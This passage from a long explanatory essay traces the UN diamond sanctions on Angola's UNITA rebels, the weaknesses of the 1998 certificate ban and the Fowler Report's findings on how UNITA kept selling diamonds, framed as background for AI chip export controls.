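# How UN sanctions on UNITA and the Fowler Report led to the Kimberley Process, and what that suggests for AI chip controls

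## What were UNITA, conflict diamonds and the rough diamond trade?

In June 1998 the United Nations Security Council banned the import of Angolan diamonds that lacked a certificate from Angola's government. The ban targeted only a rebel army called UNITA (the National Union for the Total Independence of Angola), which kept selling its diamonds anyway. In January 2003 the major diamond countries began to apply the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme, whose members trade rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds only with one another. A ban that one rebel army had evaded thus led to a trade rule for almost all the world's rough diamonds. How that happened has some bearing on AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run AI models in data centres, because governments have a related problem with chips, although they want to shut out certain buyers rather than a seller.

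### The war in Angola

Angola won its independence from Portugal in 1975, and the movements that had fought the colonial army began fighting each other. The MPLA (Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola) formed a government with Soviet support. UNITA, led by Jonas Savimbi, fought it with help from the United States and South Africa. The foreign armies left as the Cold War was ending, and in 1991 the two sides signed the Bicesse Accords, a peace agreement that led to elections.

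Angolans voted in September 1992. President José Eduardo dos Santos of the MPLA won 49.6 per cent to Savimbi's 40.7, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions* (2000). Ten investigators wrote the report, usually called the Fowler Report after Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the committee that received it. Dos Santos had fallen just short of a majority, so there should have been a second round, but Savimbi rejected the first and went back to war. By late 1993 UNITA held over 70 per cent of the country, according to *A Rough Trade* (December 1998) by the British campaign group Global Witness. Global Witness puts deaths in those years at 300,000 in some passages and 500,000 in others, so neither figure is very reliable.

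The government's army regained ground during 1994, and on 20 November both sides signed the Lusaka Protocol, which required UNITA to demobilise its troops and hand its territory back to the state. For the next four years both sides broke the ceasefire without returning to full-scale war. UNITA attacked civilians and stockpiled fuel, and in June 1997 the government captured some of UNITA's diamond areas. By December 1998 government forces had surrounded Savimbi's headquarters at Andulo and Bailundo, and the two sides were at war again.

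### Why UNITA lived on diamonds

Foreign backers funded UNITA during the Cold War. In *War, Peace and Diamonds in Angola*, Pearce writes that UNITA alienated them by returning to war in 1992, and he thinks it could not have kept fighting the Angolan army for another decade without the diamond trade. The government controlled the offshore oil, while UNITA held much of the north-east, including the Cuango river valley, where diamonds lie near the surface.

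UNITA worked some diamond mines itself, partly with requisitioned labour, took a share of what independent diggers found, and let outside buyers operate in its territory for a commission. Diamonds brought in far more money than any other source. The UN Security Council's Panel of Experts thought that landing fees and other levies may have earned UNITA as much as US$5 million a month at their peak in 1996–1997. That is $60 million a year, at a time when Global Witness put UNITA's diamond income at $700 million.

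UNITA also stored its wealth in diamonds. Savimbi distrusted banks, with good reason after the Security Council moved to freeze UNITA's assets in 1998, and that much cash would have been hard to store and move. He kept packets of rough stones under his personal control and released them as needed. Arms dealers accepted them as payment.

The usual figure for UNITA's diamond income between 1992 and 1998, US$3.7 billion, is an estimate by Global Witness. Global Witness added up annual figures: $600 million a year for 1992 to 1994, $320 million for 1995, $700 million a year for 1996 and 1997, and $200 million for 1998, after UNITA had withdrawn from important diamond areas. The 1998 figure came from a newspaper and the rest from country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business. Global Witness called the total a minimum.

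The estimate is uncertain. Three identical years in a row look more like an average than a count. A late 1996 report by the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted by Global Witness, put UNITA's sales at about $1.5 billion over much of the period since the elections, while Global Witness's own figures add up to $2.1 billion by the end of 1995. Diggers also often split their finds equally with whoever controlled the ground, so the value of the stones from UNITA's territory was not the same as UNITA's income. An estimate of several hundred million dollars a year in the good years seems safe, but a figure given to a decimal place does not.

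UNITA was decisively defeated despite its large diamond revenue, and Hoekstra (2019) starts from this fact in *Conflict diamonds and the Angolan Civil War (1992–2002)*. UNITA struggled to turn the revenue into the goods and services an army needs, and its reliance on a single export left it vulnerable to sanctions.

Journalists called such stones "conflict diamonds" or "blood diamonds", terms that *Dirty Diamonds* (Smillie 2002) dates only to the middle of 2000. Ian Smillie had served on a similar UN panel for Sierra Leone, where another rebel army was funding itself with diamonds. In December 2000 the UN General Assembly defined conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements use to finance their military activities, including attempts to overthrow legitimate governments. Because the definition covered only rebels, it excluded stones from the mining interests of generals in Angola's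 own army. Global Witness reports a widespread belief that income from these interests helped to keep the generals loyal.

### From the riverbed to the jeweller

Rebels can exploit diamonds only where the geology allows it. Diamonds reach the surface in pipes of a volcanic rock called kimberlite. Mining a pipe takes heavy machinery and a lot of capital, but a company can fence off the site. Over millions of years, however, weather breaks down the rock and rivers carry the diamonds away, leaving them in gravel over wide areas, often within a few feet of the surface. One person with a shovel and a sieve can mine these alluvial deposits when the fighting permits, and they are too spread out to fence. Much of Angola's diamond production in the 1990s was alluvial.

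Diggers, whom Angolans call *garimpeiros*, are usually unlicensed and often in debt to the people who supply their tools. They sell to local buyers, who combine stones from different diggers. In government-held Angola, many of these buyers worked on commission for five licensed buying companies, and the stones left the capital, Luanda, under official certificates. Dealers in trading centres such as Antwerp and Tel Aviv then sort the parcels by size, colour and quality, split and recombine them, and sell them on, sometimes several times. The stones go next to polishers and finally to jewellers, who set and sell them. In 2000 India produced polished stones worth $6.8 billion, more than half of the world total, according to trade figures that Smillie reproduces.

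Most of the money in the diamond trade is at the retail end. The rough diamonds mined worldwide in 2000 were worth about $7.5 billion. Shoppers that year spent $57.6 billion on diamond jewellery, of which the diamonds themselves made up $13.7 billion. The businesses with the most to lose from a scandal were therefore far from the Angolan rivers where diamonds were mined.

In the 1990s, customs services mostly recorded a diamond's provenance, the place from which it was last shipped, and often entered it under the heading of origin, which means the place where it was mined. Smillie gives an example from 1999, when Britain imported £107 million of unsorted rough diamonds and attributed 41 per cent of them to Switzerland, which has no diamond mines. Swiss statistics showed almost no such diamonds entering the country, because Switzerland did not count goods that passed through the free trade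 zones at Zurich and Geneva airports. Dealers had issued new invoices there, and the stones were then recorded as Swiss. After sorting in London, many went back to Switzerland as British diamonds and then on to Israel as Swiss ones, and none of this required forged documents.

Accounts differ on whether an expert could tell where rough diamonds came from by looking at them, without relying on their papers. Global Witness found traders who said they could name the mine from an unmixed parcel, and noted that Angola's stones are unusually good and look different from most of those from neighbouring Congo. De Beers, the dominant company in the trade, told the group that a buyer in Tel Aviv or New York had no idea where stones came from: "they could be diamonds from the moon." Smillie (2005), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, writes that an expert might be able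 to say that a parcel was not from Namibia but could hardly say where it was from, and that not even the best expert could separate stones from several countries once dealers had mixed them. Together, these accounts suggest that a buyer near the Angolan border had a fair chance of identifying the origin of a fresh parcel, but a dealer three sales later did not.

Experts try to use a rough diamond's natural surface and shape to identify where it was mined. Cutting and polishing remove these features, along with up to half the stone's weight, and nobody in the dispute claimed to be able to tell where a polished diamond came from. A certificate of origin, the government document stating where a parcel was mined, is therefore useful only while the diamonds are rough, because once they are polished there is nothing to check it against.

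### De Beers and Antwerp

The trade involved thousands of diggers and dealers, but it ran through two chokepoints. One was De Beers, a South African company founded by Cecil Rhodes in 1880, which had dominated the market since the 1930s. Its own mines and its partnerships with African governments produced about half of the world's gem diamonds by value. Its selling arm in London, the Central Selling Organisation, marketed these and stones it bought from other producers. It sold to fewer than 200 chosen customers, called "sightholders", at about ten sales a year. De Beers chose the stones in each customer's box and set the price, and customers rarely refused. By the company's own account, the organisation handled about 80 per cent of the world's rough production, and its sales in 1997 were $4.64 billion. Its share was falling, and by 2002 Smillie put it at no more than 60 per cent.

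To keep prices steady, De Beers held back stock when demand was weak and bought up stones that might otherwise have flooded the market. It bought Angolan diamonds, through offices in Antwerp and Africa, because they were plentiful, mostly of gem quality and largely outside any contract. Its chairman boasted in the 1992 annual report that the company had bought about two-thirds of the increased supply from Angola, at a time when UNITA controlled many of the diamond areas. No UN measure forbade these purchases until July 1998, though Human Rights Watch, a campaign organisation, had complained in 1994 that the trade in stones from rebel territory broke Angolan law.

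The rough diamond trade was also concentrated in Antwerp. The UN Security Council's Panel said the Belgian city handled nearly 80 per cent of the world's trade in rough diamonds, with a turnover of about $5 billion a year. This is consistent with De Beers's 80 per cent share, because the same diamond could pass through both. De Beers sold it in London to a sightholder, usually an Antwerp dealer, who resold it in Antwerp. Smillie, writing in 2005, put the city's share as high as 90 per cent, while Global Witness said only that more than half of the world's diamonds passed through it, counting rough, polished and industrial stones together. On any of these figures, a government could control most of the rough diamond trade with the cooperation of one company and one city, which is true of few other commodities.

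### What a Chapter VII sanction is

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order measures short of force, such as a halt to trade, once it has found that a situation threatens international peace. Nine of the Council's fifteen members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members can veto. The order binds every member of the UN, whereas an ordinary General Assembly resolution is only a recommendation.

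The Security Council cannot fine a dealer or search an aircraft, and UNITA, as a rebel movement, was not a UN member. In practice, the Council imposed sanctions on UNITA by instructing governments to stop people and companies under their jurisdiction from doing business with it. Each government had to put the instruction into its own law and enforce it with its own customs officers and police. The European Union adopted its regulations on 28 July 1998, four weeks after the diamond ban took effect. Switzerland did not join the UN until 2002, so it was not obliged to comply. It imposed the measures only on 25 November 1998, according to Global Witness, although one of De Beers' two main companies had its registered office in Lucerne. A Sanctions Committee made up of all the Council's members oversaw the measures from New York and depended heavily on what governments chose to tell it.

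The Council said repeatedly that it wanted to bring UNITA back to the agreements it had signed, not to punish it. It therefore tightened the sanctions in steps, each after UNITA had broken another commitment, and did not add diamonds until late in the process.

### Timeline, 1993 to 2003

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1993 | The Security Council bans the sale of arms and fuel to UNITA. |
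| November 1994 | Angola's government and UNITA sign the Lusaka Protocol. |
| October 1997 | The Council restricts travel by senior UNITA officials and orders states to close the movement's offices abroad. |
| June 1998 | The Council bans Angolan diamonds without a government certificate, with effect from 1 July. |
| December 1998 | Global Witness publishes *A Rough Trade* as full-scale war returns to Angola. |
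| May 1999 | The Council establishes the Panel of Experts to find out who is breaking the sanctions. |
| March 2000 | Fowler sends the Panel's findings, the Fowler Report, to the Council. |
| May 2000 | South Africa brings governments, diamond companies and campaigners together in Kimberley. |
| February 2002 | Savimbi dies in a gunfight with government troops. |
| January 2003 | The certification scheme starts, two months after governments agreed on it at Interlaken in Switzerland. |

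## What did the Security Council ban in 1998, and why was the ban poorly enforced?

The 1998 diamond ban was part of the third round of UN sanctions on UNITA. The ban is one clause long, and much of the later trouble enforcing it came from what the Security Council left out.

### Three rounds of sanctions

The Council adopted resolution 864 on 15 September 1993, a year after the election whose result Savimbi rejected. It required states to stop the sale of weapons, military equipment and fuel to anywhere in Angola except points of entry listed by the Angolan government. Customs officers only had to check where a shipment was going, not whether UNITA was the real buyer. *Letter dated 4 June 1999 from the Chairman of the Security Council Committee* (Fowler, 1999) reprints the main paragraphs of all three rounds of sanctions, and shows that the Council was already threatening trade measures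 in 1993 if there was no effective ceasefire by 1 November. The Council then took almost five years to restrict the diamond trade.

In resolution 1127, of 28 August 1997, the Council told states to keep out senior UNITA officials and their adult relatives, cancel their visas and close UNITA's offices. States also had to turn away aircraft flying to or from any place in Angola not on the government's list. The Council made these measures conditional on UNITA's behaviour and imposed them on 29 October, in resolution 1135, according to the UN's history of its Angolan mission.

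The Council imposed a third round of sanctions on 12 June 1998, when it unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1173 (1998) on the situation in Angola*. UNITA was still refusing to hand over four localities, including Savimbi's bases at Andulo and Bailundo. Paragraph 11 required every state except Angola to freeze the funds of UNITA, its senior officials and their adult relatives. (The Fowler Report dates this freeze to 1997, but resolution 1127 contains only a warning that financial restrictions might follow.) Paragraph 12 banned official contacts with UNITA's leaders in the areas they held, diamonds without a government certificate, and the supply of mining equipment, vehicles and boats to those areas.

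The measures were due to start on 25 June unless UNITA gave up the four localities by 23 June. On 24 June, after a letter from the Secretary-General, *Security Council resolution 1176 (1998) on the situation in Angola* moved the start to one minute past midnight, New York time, on 1 July. It also gave states until 22 July, instead of 15 July, to report what they had done. UNITA still did not comply, and the ban took effect.

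### What paragraph 12(b) left to others

Paragraph 12(b) required every state to prohibit "the direct or indirect import from Angola" of diamonds outside the government's "Certificate of Origin regime". The word "indirect" extended the ban to Angolan stones that had passed through other countries.

The clause on diamonds does not mention UNITA, and it made a diamond's legality depend on its paperwork, not on who had sold it. Nobody could lawfully import a stone without a certificate, even if an unlicensed digger had found it on government land, but they could import a UNITA stone if someone had obtained a genuine certificate for it in Luanda. The Council probably could not have based the rule on the seller, since nothing about a diamond shows who sold it. But a rule about paperwork works only if the people who issue and check the papers do their jobs, and in this case those people were in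 Angola, the importing countries and every country in between.

The ban depended on Angola's government to certify only stones from territory it controlled, use a form that was hard to forge, and tell foreign customs services whose signatures to accept. The Council set no standard for the certificate and appointed nobody to inspect the system. The journalist François Misser (1999), in *How Unita Beats UN Gems Embargo*, reported that Belgium had asked Luanda for a list of authorised signatories but had received no answer by December 1998, five months into the ban. Without that list, officials in Antwerp could not reliably tell valid signatures from fake ones. In May 1999 the managers of Endiama, Angola's state diamond company, were still promising Fowler better export controls, including a redesigned certificate.

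Importing states had to recognise Angolan diamonds, which was hard because only Angolan diamonds needed a certificate. An importer who declared a parcel as Congolese did not have to produce one, and customs then had to show that the declaration was false. That was close to impossible once dealers had mixed the stones. *Mazal U'Bracha*, an Israeli diamond magazine that Misser cites, also pointed out that nobody could distinguish stones that dealers had bought before the embargo from Endiama's official production.

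For the ban to work, countries along the route had to avoid passing off Angolan diamonds as their own. Angola's neighbours, like all other countries, were required to keep out uncertified Angolan diamonds, but the Council did not require them to certify their own exports or to show that they had mined as much as they shipped. Once a parcel had been re-exported under a neighbour's papers, the next customs officer had no reason to ask for an Angolan certificate.

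This last gap seems the most serious of the three. Even if Angola's certificates had been perfect, UNITA's buyers could have done without them by saying the stones came from another country. Closing the gap would have meant requiring a certificate for every rough diamond, wherever it was mined, and the Council did not attempt that in 1998.

### How the European Union wrote the ban into law

The European Union's version of the ban mattered most because Antwerp and De Beers's London selling organisation were both in the EU. The ban is in Article 1 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1705/98* (1998), which took effect on 1 August 1998. The regulation applied directly in all fifteen member states, so no parliament had to pass a separate import ban.

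Article 1 of the European law prohibited the import, direct or indirect, of diamonds "originating in or coming from Angola" without a certificate issued by Angola's government. This was more precise than the UN text because it covered both where a diamond was mined and where it was shipped from. A stone from the Cuango valley that arrived through Zurich was illegal without a certificate, even if an invoice described it as Swiss. The law therefore covered relabelled diamonds, but it gave customs officers no way to detect them and, like the UN text, required no certificate for diamonds from other countries.

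Article 7 also left each member state to decide how to punish a breach. Until a state passed new penalties, those it had adopted for the 1997 sanctions applied. Article 5 prohibited helping others to get round the ban, but only if the person did so "knowingly and intentionally". A dealer who bought a mixed parcel without asking questions would have been hard to convict under that article.

In March 1999 Jan De Kesel, head of the Diamond High Council, Antwerp's industry body, claimed that the Belgian authorities were "rigorously" respecting the sanctions. He told Misser that the real problem was in Angola and its neighbours, and that he did not know whether Tel Aviv had taken similar steps. He may well have been sincere. Officials could demand a certificate for every parcel declared as Angolan, as the rule required, and still let in UNITA's diamonds if they were declared as coming from another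 country.

### Why little happened in the first months

The Council debated resolution 1173 for less than an hour. The United Nations' *Council to Impose Measures Against UNITA, Effective 25 June, Unless It Cooperates* (1998) summarizes the meeting. In it, delegates from Britain, Brazil, Costa Rica, Russia, China, Sweden and Gambia talk about UNITA's broken promises and the signal the vote would send, but none mentions how anyone would check a certificate. Sweden's delegate thought the delay before the measures started would itself push UNITA to comply. The Council seems to have seen the sanctions mainly as a threat, and to have thought less about how to run them if the threat failed.

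The Sanctions Committee was late as well. It adopted its guidelines on 17 July, sixteen days after the ban took effect, and asked states to describe their measures by 22 July, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Committee Concerning Situation in Angola Adopts Revised Consolidated Guidelines* (1998). The previous round suggested that many would miss the deadline. Reports on the 1997 travel and flight measures were due by 1 November 1997, but an addendum to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 20 February 1998 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1998) shows that the Committee was still recording new replies on 20 July 1998.

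The Committee had no investigators to find out what the silent states were doing. Under resolution 864 it could read states' reports, ask for more information and consider violations that states brought to its attention. A government letting UNITA's diamonds through was unlikely to report itself. At a United Nations briefing in March 1998, a Mr Mahugu, speaking for the Committee, said, "The Security Council relies on the cooperation of Member States". He was talking about the travel ban, but the diamond ban depended on the same cooperation.

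The Council also set no penalty for states that failed to prosecute people who broke the sanctions. It had called on states to prosecute them in 1993, but resolution 1173 still did not add a penalty for states that didn't. When Fowler toured the region in May 1999, several governments there had still not put the sanctions into national law. In those countries, smuggling UNITA's diamonds might not have been a crime under the sanctions.

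Human Rights Watch (2000) wrote that between 1993 and January 1999 the UN "largely turned a blind eye" to violations. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, but the Security Council's own actions support its judgement. In December 1998, more than five years after the first round of sanctions, the Council was still urging all member states to implement all three rounds fully.

The ban changed how UNITA's diamonds were sold. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that they had traded openly in Johannesburg, Antwerp and Tel Aviv before the embargo. By the end of 1998 they had disappeared from Antwerp's open market because trading companies and cutters were buying them privately. Dealers who had known the routes and quantities could no longer track them, and the trade became harder to police. The change may also have lowered the price UNITA received, although the newspaper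 gives no figure.

### Fowler's visits and his 19 recommendations

The Committee became much more active when Fowler took over as chairman in January 1999. That month it put the diamond trade on its agenda and authorised him to discuss reported violations with Angola's neighbours. On 18 February the Council endorsed recommendations from the Committee. Fowler, who was also the Council's president, announced the endorsement in the United Nations' *Security Council Endorses Angola Sanctions Committee Recommendations* (1999).

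From 10 to 27 May, Fowler travelled to Angola, Botswana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and met three presidents and all seven foreign ministers. He went to remind governments of their obligations and to ask what would make the sanctions work, but he had no mandate to investigate particular cases. Nobody he met believed that anyone could stop UNITA's trade completely, but most agreed that the sanctions could do far more damage to it. UNITA responded with a statement calling the sanctions "unjust and excessive", which Fowler printed at the back of his report.

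He also met the chairman and several directors of De Beers, who said they wanted to be part of the solution to the war. Global Witness reminded journalists that one of them, Gary Ralfe, had said in October 1997 that the company bought many stones from UNITA's areas second-hand in Antwerp and Tel Aviv. In June 1999 the group complained that De Beers had still not explained what it had changed since the ban.

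Fowler's first report, dated 4 June 1999 (S/1999/644), contains 14 recommendations. Four of them bear directly on the gaps in the diamond ban:

- The Secretary-General should study whether the UN could post civilian monitors with customs experience at likely transit points. Fowler suggested places in thirteen countries, from Burkina Faso to Ukraine.
- Diamond companies and the industry bodies in Antwerp, Tel Aviv, Mumbai and New York should each appoint someone to work with the Committee on practical controls. Fowler's examples were standard certificates of origin for all diamond-producing countries and the confiscation, on entry to the main trading countries, of any parcel without a valid one.
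- Expert panels, which the Council had just decided to set up, should advise on placing UN monitors in the major diamond exchanges to identify and seize UNITA's stones.
- States should make breaking the sanctions a crime with specific penalties, and the Secretary-General should supply model laws.

Standard certificates were the most important of these ideas, although Fowler offered them only as an example. If every producing country had to certify its diamonds, a smuggler who avoided the Angolan certificate by naming another country would need that country's certificate instead. Monitors in the diamond exchanges looked less promising, because they would have inspected parcels that dealers had already mixed.

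In July Fowler visited Europe's diamond markets and the police organisation Interpol in Lyon, and attended a meeting of African ministers in Algiers. His second report (S/1999/829) brought his total number of recommendations to 19 (United Nations, *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General*, 1999). On diamonds, he mainly recommended that interested states harmonise their procedures and documents for importing and exporting rough stones (United Nations, *Chairman of Security Council Committee Established to Monitor Sanctions Against UNITA*, 1999). He also recommended that southern African governments share information about sanctions violations and that Interpol form a working group on them (IPS, *Canada Urges Tighter UN Sanctions*, 1999).

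When he presented the report on 29 July, Fowler told the Council that UNITA would probably go on selling diamonds however well states policed the ban. He hoped to push the trade onto the black market, so that UNITA earned less and could buy fewer weapons. Britain and France spoke in favour of certificates of origin. Slovenia's ambassador, Danilo Türk, said the effort "should not be seen as a precedent" for other sanctions.

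Global Witness had welcomed many of the recommendations in the first report, but in August 1999 it criticised the second in a press release, *Will UN Realpolitik Handicap UN Angola Sanctions Committee's Expert Panels*. Fowler had written that African states would largely determine whether the sanctions succeeded. Global Witness thought he should concentrate on the markets that bought UNITA's diamonds and the businesses that sold it weapons. It had a point, since controls in Antwerp could reach most of the world's rough diamonds, while smugglers could choose among many African borders. But Fowler's proposals to confiscate parcels, monitor the exchanges and harmonise import documents did apply to the markets. He could not provide evidence about who was buying from UNITA, and the Council had left that task to the Panel of Experts.

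## How did UNITA go on selling diamonds, according to the Fowler Report?

The Security Council created the Panel of Experts in resolution 1237, on 7 May 1999. It gave the Panel six months to find out who was breaking the sanctions against UNITA and how, and to say how the Council could make the sanctions work better. The ten members first met in New York on 26 August, under Anders Möllander, a Swedish ambassador. Four came from southern Africa (Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe) and the rest from China, France, Russia, Switzerland and the United States.

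The Council had planned for one group to study arms and another diamonds, money, fuel and travel. The members decided to work as a single panel, which proved sensible because UNITA often paid for weapons in diamonds and the same people handled both. They visited nearly 30 countries and spoke to officials, police, intelligence sources, diamond companies, campaigners and journalists.

The Panel found its best witnesses late in its investigation, after government troops captured Savimbi's headquarters at Andulo in October 1999 and some of his officers changed sides. In January 2000 Fowler went to Luanda with two members of the Panel and interviewed defectors on video. One defector, Jacinto Bandua, had been in charge of buying UNITA's arms and fuel from 1996 to 1998. Another, Alcides Lucas Kangunga, known as Kallias, had represented UNITA in Togo and later worked in its foreign intelligence service.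 His brother Aristides had placed Savimbi's satellite telephone calls, José Antonio Gil had run the control tower at Andulo, and Araujo Sakaita was Savimbi's son. Fowler's team met them at the UN mission's headquarters, with no Angolan officials in the room, and gave the government no transcript.

### How far can the witnesses be trusted?

The UN Security Council's Panel used information only if more than one source it trusted had confirmed it. Before naming a political leader, it required direct evidence and confirmation from at least two other sources it considered credible. It required comparable proof for other people outside UNITA, such as arms brokers and diamond dealers. The Panel accepted that this would leave some important people unnamed.

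These rules made it hard for one witness with a grudge to get a president named, but they gave less protection against several witnesses who had the same reason to lie. The Panel counted its sources but did not say they had to be independent, and it left most of them unnamed, so readers could not check whether they were. The officers among the defectors had joined the Angolan army at their old ranks and now depended on UNITA's enemy for their living. But they had held different jobs, so one could sometimes confirm another's story from his own experience. For example, Bandua described how Savimbi arranged diamond sales by telephone with a friendly president, and Aristides Kangunga, who had placed the calls, confirmed it.

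Some of the governments accused made similar objections when the Council debated the report on 15 March 2000. In the UN Security Council's *4113th Meeting* (2000), the record of that afternoon's session, Togo's representative asks how anyone could believe defectors who had all joined the government's army. He also says that Savimbi's son had not defected but had been kidnapped from Togo. Burkina Faso's representative complains that the charge against his president came from Bandua alone. The Panel had claimed many sources for that charge, but Bandua was the only one it named as having been at the meeting where the president and Savimbi sealed their friendship.

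France's delegate said the experts were sometimes vague about when events happened, according to a summary of the debate by the United Nations (2000). The criticism was fair, because a diamond sale in 1996 did not break a ban that started in July 1998. Fowler replied that the Panel's standards were higher than those of most countries' courts in bribery cases. He added that the defectors had only corroborated a large body of evidence the Panel already had.

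The United Nations announced that the Council had asked in April 2000 for five new experts to follow up the Panel's leads and verify its information. These experts, the Monitoring Mechanism, found that the Panel had made a serious mistake. It had identified UNITA's main arms broker in 1993 and 1994, who called himself "Watson", as a South African named Ronnie De Decker. The UN Security Council's *Final Report of the Monitoring Mechanism on Angola Sanctions* (2000) describes how the new experts showed photographs of several men to Bandua, who had made the original identification. He did not recognise De Decker but immediately picked out Fred Rindel, a former South African officer, as Watson. Rindel admitted doing business with UNITA but denied supplying arms.

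The Panel had publicly named the wrong man as an arms dealer, despite its standard of proof. Showing Bandua a photograph in January would probably have prevented the mistake. The Mechanism also agreed to put allegations to the people concerned before publishing them. Fowler said the Panel had approached the accused governments in advance, but several complained that it had ignored their answers.

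The Panel's account of UNITA's own dealings depends heavily on the defectors. Its criticism of the diamond markets is more reliable, because it concerns rules and procedures in Luanda and Antwerp that other people could check.

### What UNITA did with its diamonds

Kallias told the Panel about a well-known Congolese dealer, one of the outside buyers who paid UNITA a commission. The dealer sometimes also sold UNITA's own stones for UNITA. A special force under UNITA's vice-president, Antonio Dembo, guarded the mines.

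By early 1996, about 100,000 miners were working for UNITA in the Cuango valley, according to the UN Security Council's Monitoring Mechanism. One soldier supervised each group, taking half of the gravel for UNITA and then the better diamonds from the workers' half. UNITA withdrew from these mines some months before the Council adopted the ban, taking a stockpile that the Mechanism valued at $250 million or more. The Mechanism thought the Council's long advance warning had given UNITA time to hide its diamond business and assets.

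The Panel found that UNITA used diamonds to buy arms, to buy friends and to store wealth. Savimbi gave stones to several African heads of state in return for favours. Kallias said he had handed Togo's president a passport-sized packet of diamonds.

Before the Council froze UNITA's assets, Savimbi ordered his officials to empty the bank accounts that governments might seize. He left some of the cash with friends abroad, two of whom he later accused of stealing from him. In February 1999 UNITA ran short of cash for a time, which the Panel put down to trouble arranging diamond sales. This suggests UNITA was already finding it harder to sell its stones, although one cash crisis is not much evidence. UNITA's diamond stockpile meant it could go on selling even if the army captured every mine, so the Panel considered controls on the trade necessary whatever happened on the battlefield.

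The Panel did not estimate how much UNITA earned from diamonds after the ban, which France criticised. A figure of $150 million for 1999 was widely quoted. The Mechanism thought the real total was almost certainly higher, because whoever made the estimate had assumed that a larger supply would have shown up on the open market. But UNITA sold many of its stones privately to cutters, who could polish or store them without anyone else in the trade noticing.

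### How an arms deal worked

UNITA ordered weapons through brokers rather than directly from the countries that made them, and it looked for brokers who would accept diamonds. The brokers found the weapons, usually in Eastern Europe, and arranged transport and any training that UNITA's soldiers needed.

UNITA paid with parcels of rough diamonds worth between US$4 million and US$5 million each. These parcels were easy to carry. At $300 a carat, the Mechanism's figure for stones from UNITA's best areas, a $4.5 million parcel would weigh about three kilograms.

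In the deals of 1993 and 1994, Watson flew to Andulo in a small jet with Joe De Decker, Ronnie's brother, who knew about diamonds. Watson negotiated the weapons first. De Decker then agreed the value of each parcel with UNITA's experts, based on the number and quality of the stones. Sometimes Watson took a parcel to Antwerp and came back with a lower offer, claiming that nobody there would pay more. UNITA's experts knew how to value a stone, and according to the Mechanism some of UNITA's people had learned this from the De Decker brothers in the 1980s. But they could not easily check what Watson had been offered in Antwerp. A middleman could charge more when it was harder for UNITA to reach the market itself.

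The Panel described Joe De Decker as a former De Beers "site holder", meaning a sightholder, one of the company's chosen customers. Some later accounts wrongly call him a De Beers shareholder.

Rindel gave the Mechanism a similar account of the diamond business, saying that he and the De Deckers had set up UNITA's sales system in 1993 and sold about a third of its diamonds. Savimbi gave him the stones, the brothers valued them, and Rindel later returned with the money and the sales documents. The De Deckers had already publicly admitted selling these diamonds to the Antwerp and Tel Aviv offices of Diamdel, a De Beers buying business. No UN sanction yet covered such sales.

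### Where UNITA met its buyers

According to the Panel, UNITA needed three things to sell diamonds: the stones themselves, safe places to meet buyers, and a market where dealers could easily resell illegal stones. Angola's army could capture the mines, and the Council could pressure the governments that protected the meetings. But only the governments and companies that ran the diamond trade could make the stones harder to resell.

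Buyers sometimes flew to Andulo, but chartering an aircraft was expensive, so they did this more often when they were also bringing weapons. UNITA's representatives also took diamonds straight to Antwerp, or met dealers in a third country whose government would protect them. They favoured Zaire until its president, Mobutu Sese Seko, lost power in 1997, and then Burkina Faso and, from 1998, Rwanda.

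A sale in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, usually began with a telephone call from Savimbi to the country's president. Marcelo Moises Dachala, a UNITA official known as Karriça, then arrived with the diamonds, and someone from the president's office met him and gave him an escort. The escort stayed with him until he left for Andulo, keeping customs officers away and protecting the diamonds and cash from robbers.

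Smugglers also took UNITA's diamonds out through Namibia and South Africa. The Panel received many reports of smuggling through Zambia but could not confirm them. It heard that a trader in South Africa mixed Angolan stones with the output of small licensed mines and then exported everything legally as South African. He also had some diamonds half polished, which hid their origin and made them look like local semi-processed stones.

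By late 2000, UNITA had lost Andulo and was selling diamonds in three main ways, according to the Mechanism. It held tenders in other countries, at which dealers bid for parcels, and it sold through South Africa's small open market, including in the Kimberley region. It also sold to a small trader who bought stones from several African countries on behalf of a larger cutter. The trader sent them through tax havens, and by the time they reached the cutter nobody could tell where they had come from. The Mechanism found hardly any recorded imports into South Africa valuable enough to be UNITA's gems and concluded that UNITA or its brokers were smuggling them in.

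### Why Angola's certificates failed

Almost anyone in Angola could legally own, buy or sell diamonds, and the government could not reliably tell where a stone came from when it issued the certificate in Luanda.

The five licensed companies' buyers worked on commission, so they had a financial reason not to ask where the stones came from. By the time the diamonds reached Luanda, nobody could tell stones dug in UNITA's territory from those dug in government territory, and the Panel doubted that anyone had asked where they came from.

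The Panel had no doubt that some diamonds from UNITA's areas left Angola this way. Savimbi apparently preferred not to sell his own stones on the domestic market. But UNITA had already taken its share from the diggers, so it profited from the certified diamonds too. Officials on both sides of the war were reportedly also selling stones privately.

The Panel described the ban as covering diamonds bought from areas under UNITA's control, but resolution 1173 allowed imports of any diamond with a genuine certificate. An unforgeable certificate would therefore have made no difference. To enforce the ban, the Angolan government had to control purchases before it issued certificates.

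Angola began to tighten its control of diamond buying in January 2000, when it gave a single company, ASCorp, the sole right to buy diamonds. Buyers now needed licences that lasted only three months, and the authorities planned to trace each parcel back to its seller by computer. Angola also closed the other official buying offices in Luanda and stopped other businesses from importing large amounts of dollars, to make it harder for illegal buyers to pay for stones. The Mechanism credited the Panel's criticism for the change. But ASCorp was created two months before the Panel's report, so the government was at most responding to the Panel's inquiries. The Mechanism received detailed briefings in Luanda but did not have time to visit the buying offices, so it could not say whether the new system worked.

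### Why Antwerp's controls failed

In the diamond trade, the Panel criticized Antwerp most sharply. It wrote that the city's "extremely lax controls" made illegal trading easier and perhaps even encouraged it.

Registration with the Diamond High Council, Antwerp's industry body, was voluntary, and dealers could trade legally without it. About 3,500 traders had registered. The Panel estimated that another 4,000 to 5,000 dealers, jewellers, manufacturers and brokers worked in a "grey" market outside the system. The industry could not put a dealer out of business by expelling him from the register, and it had not tried. The Panel named two men who it said were known in the trade to deal in UNITA's diamonds, but the industry had neither exposed nor blacklisted them.

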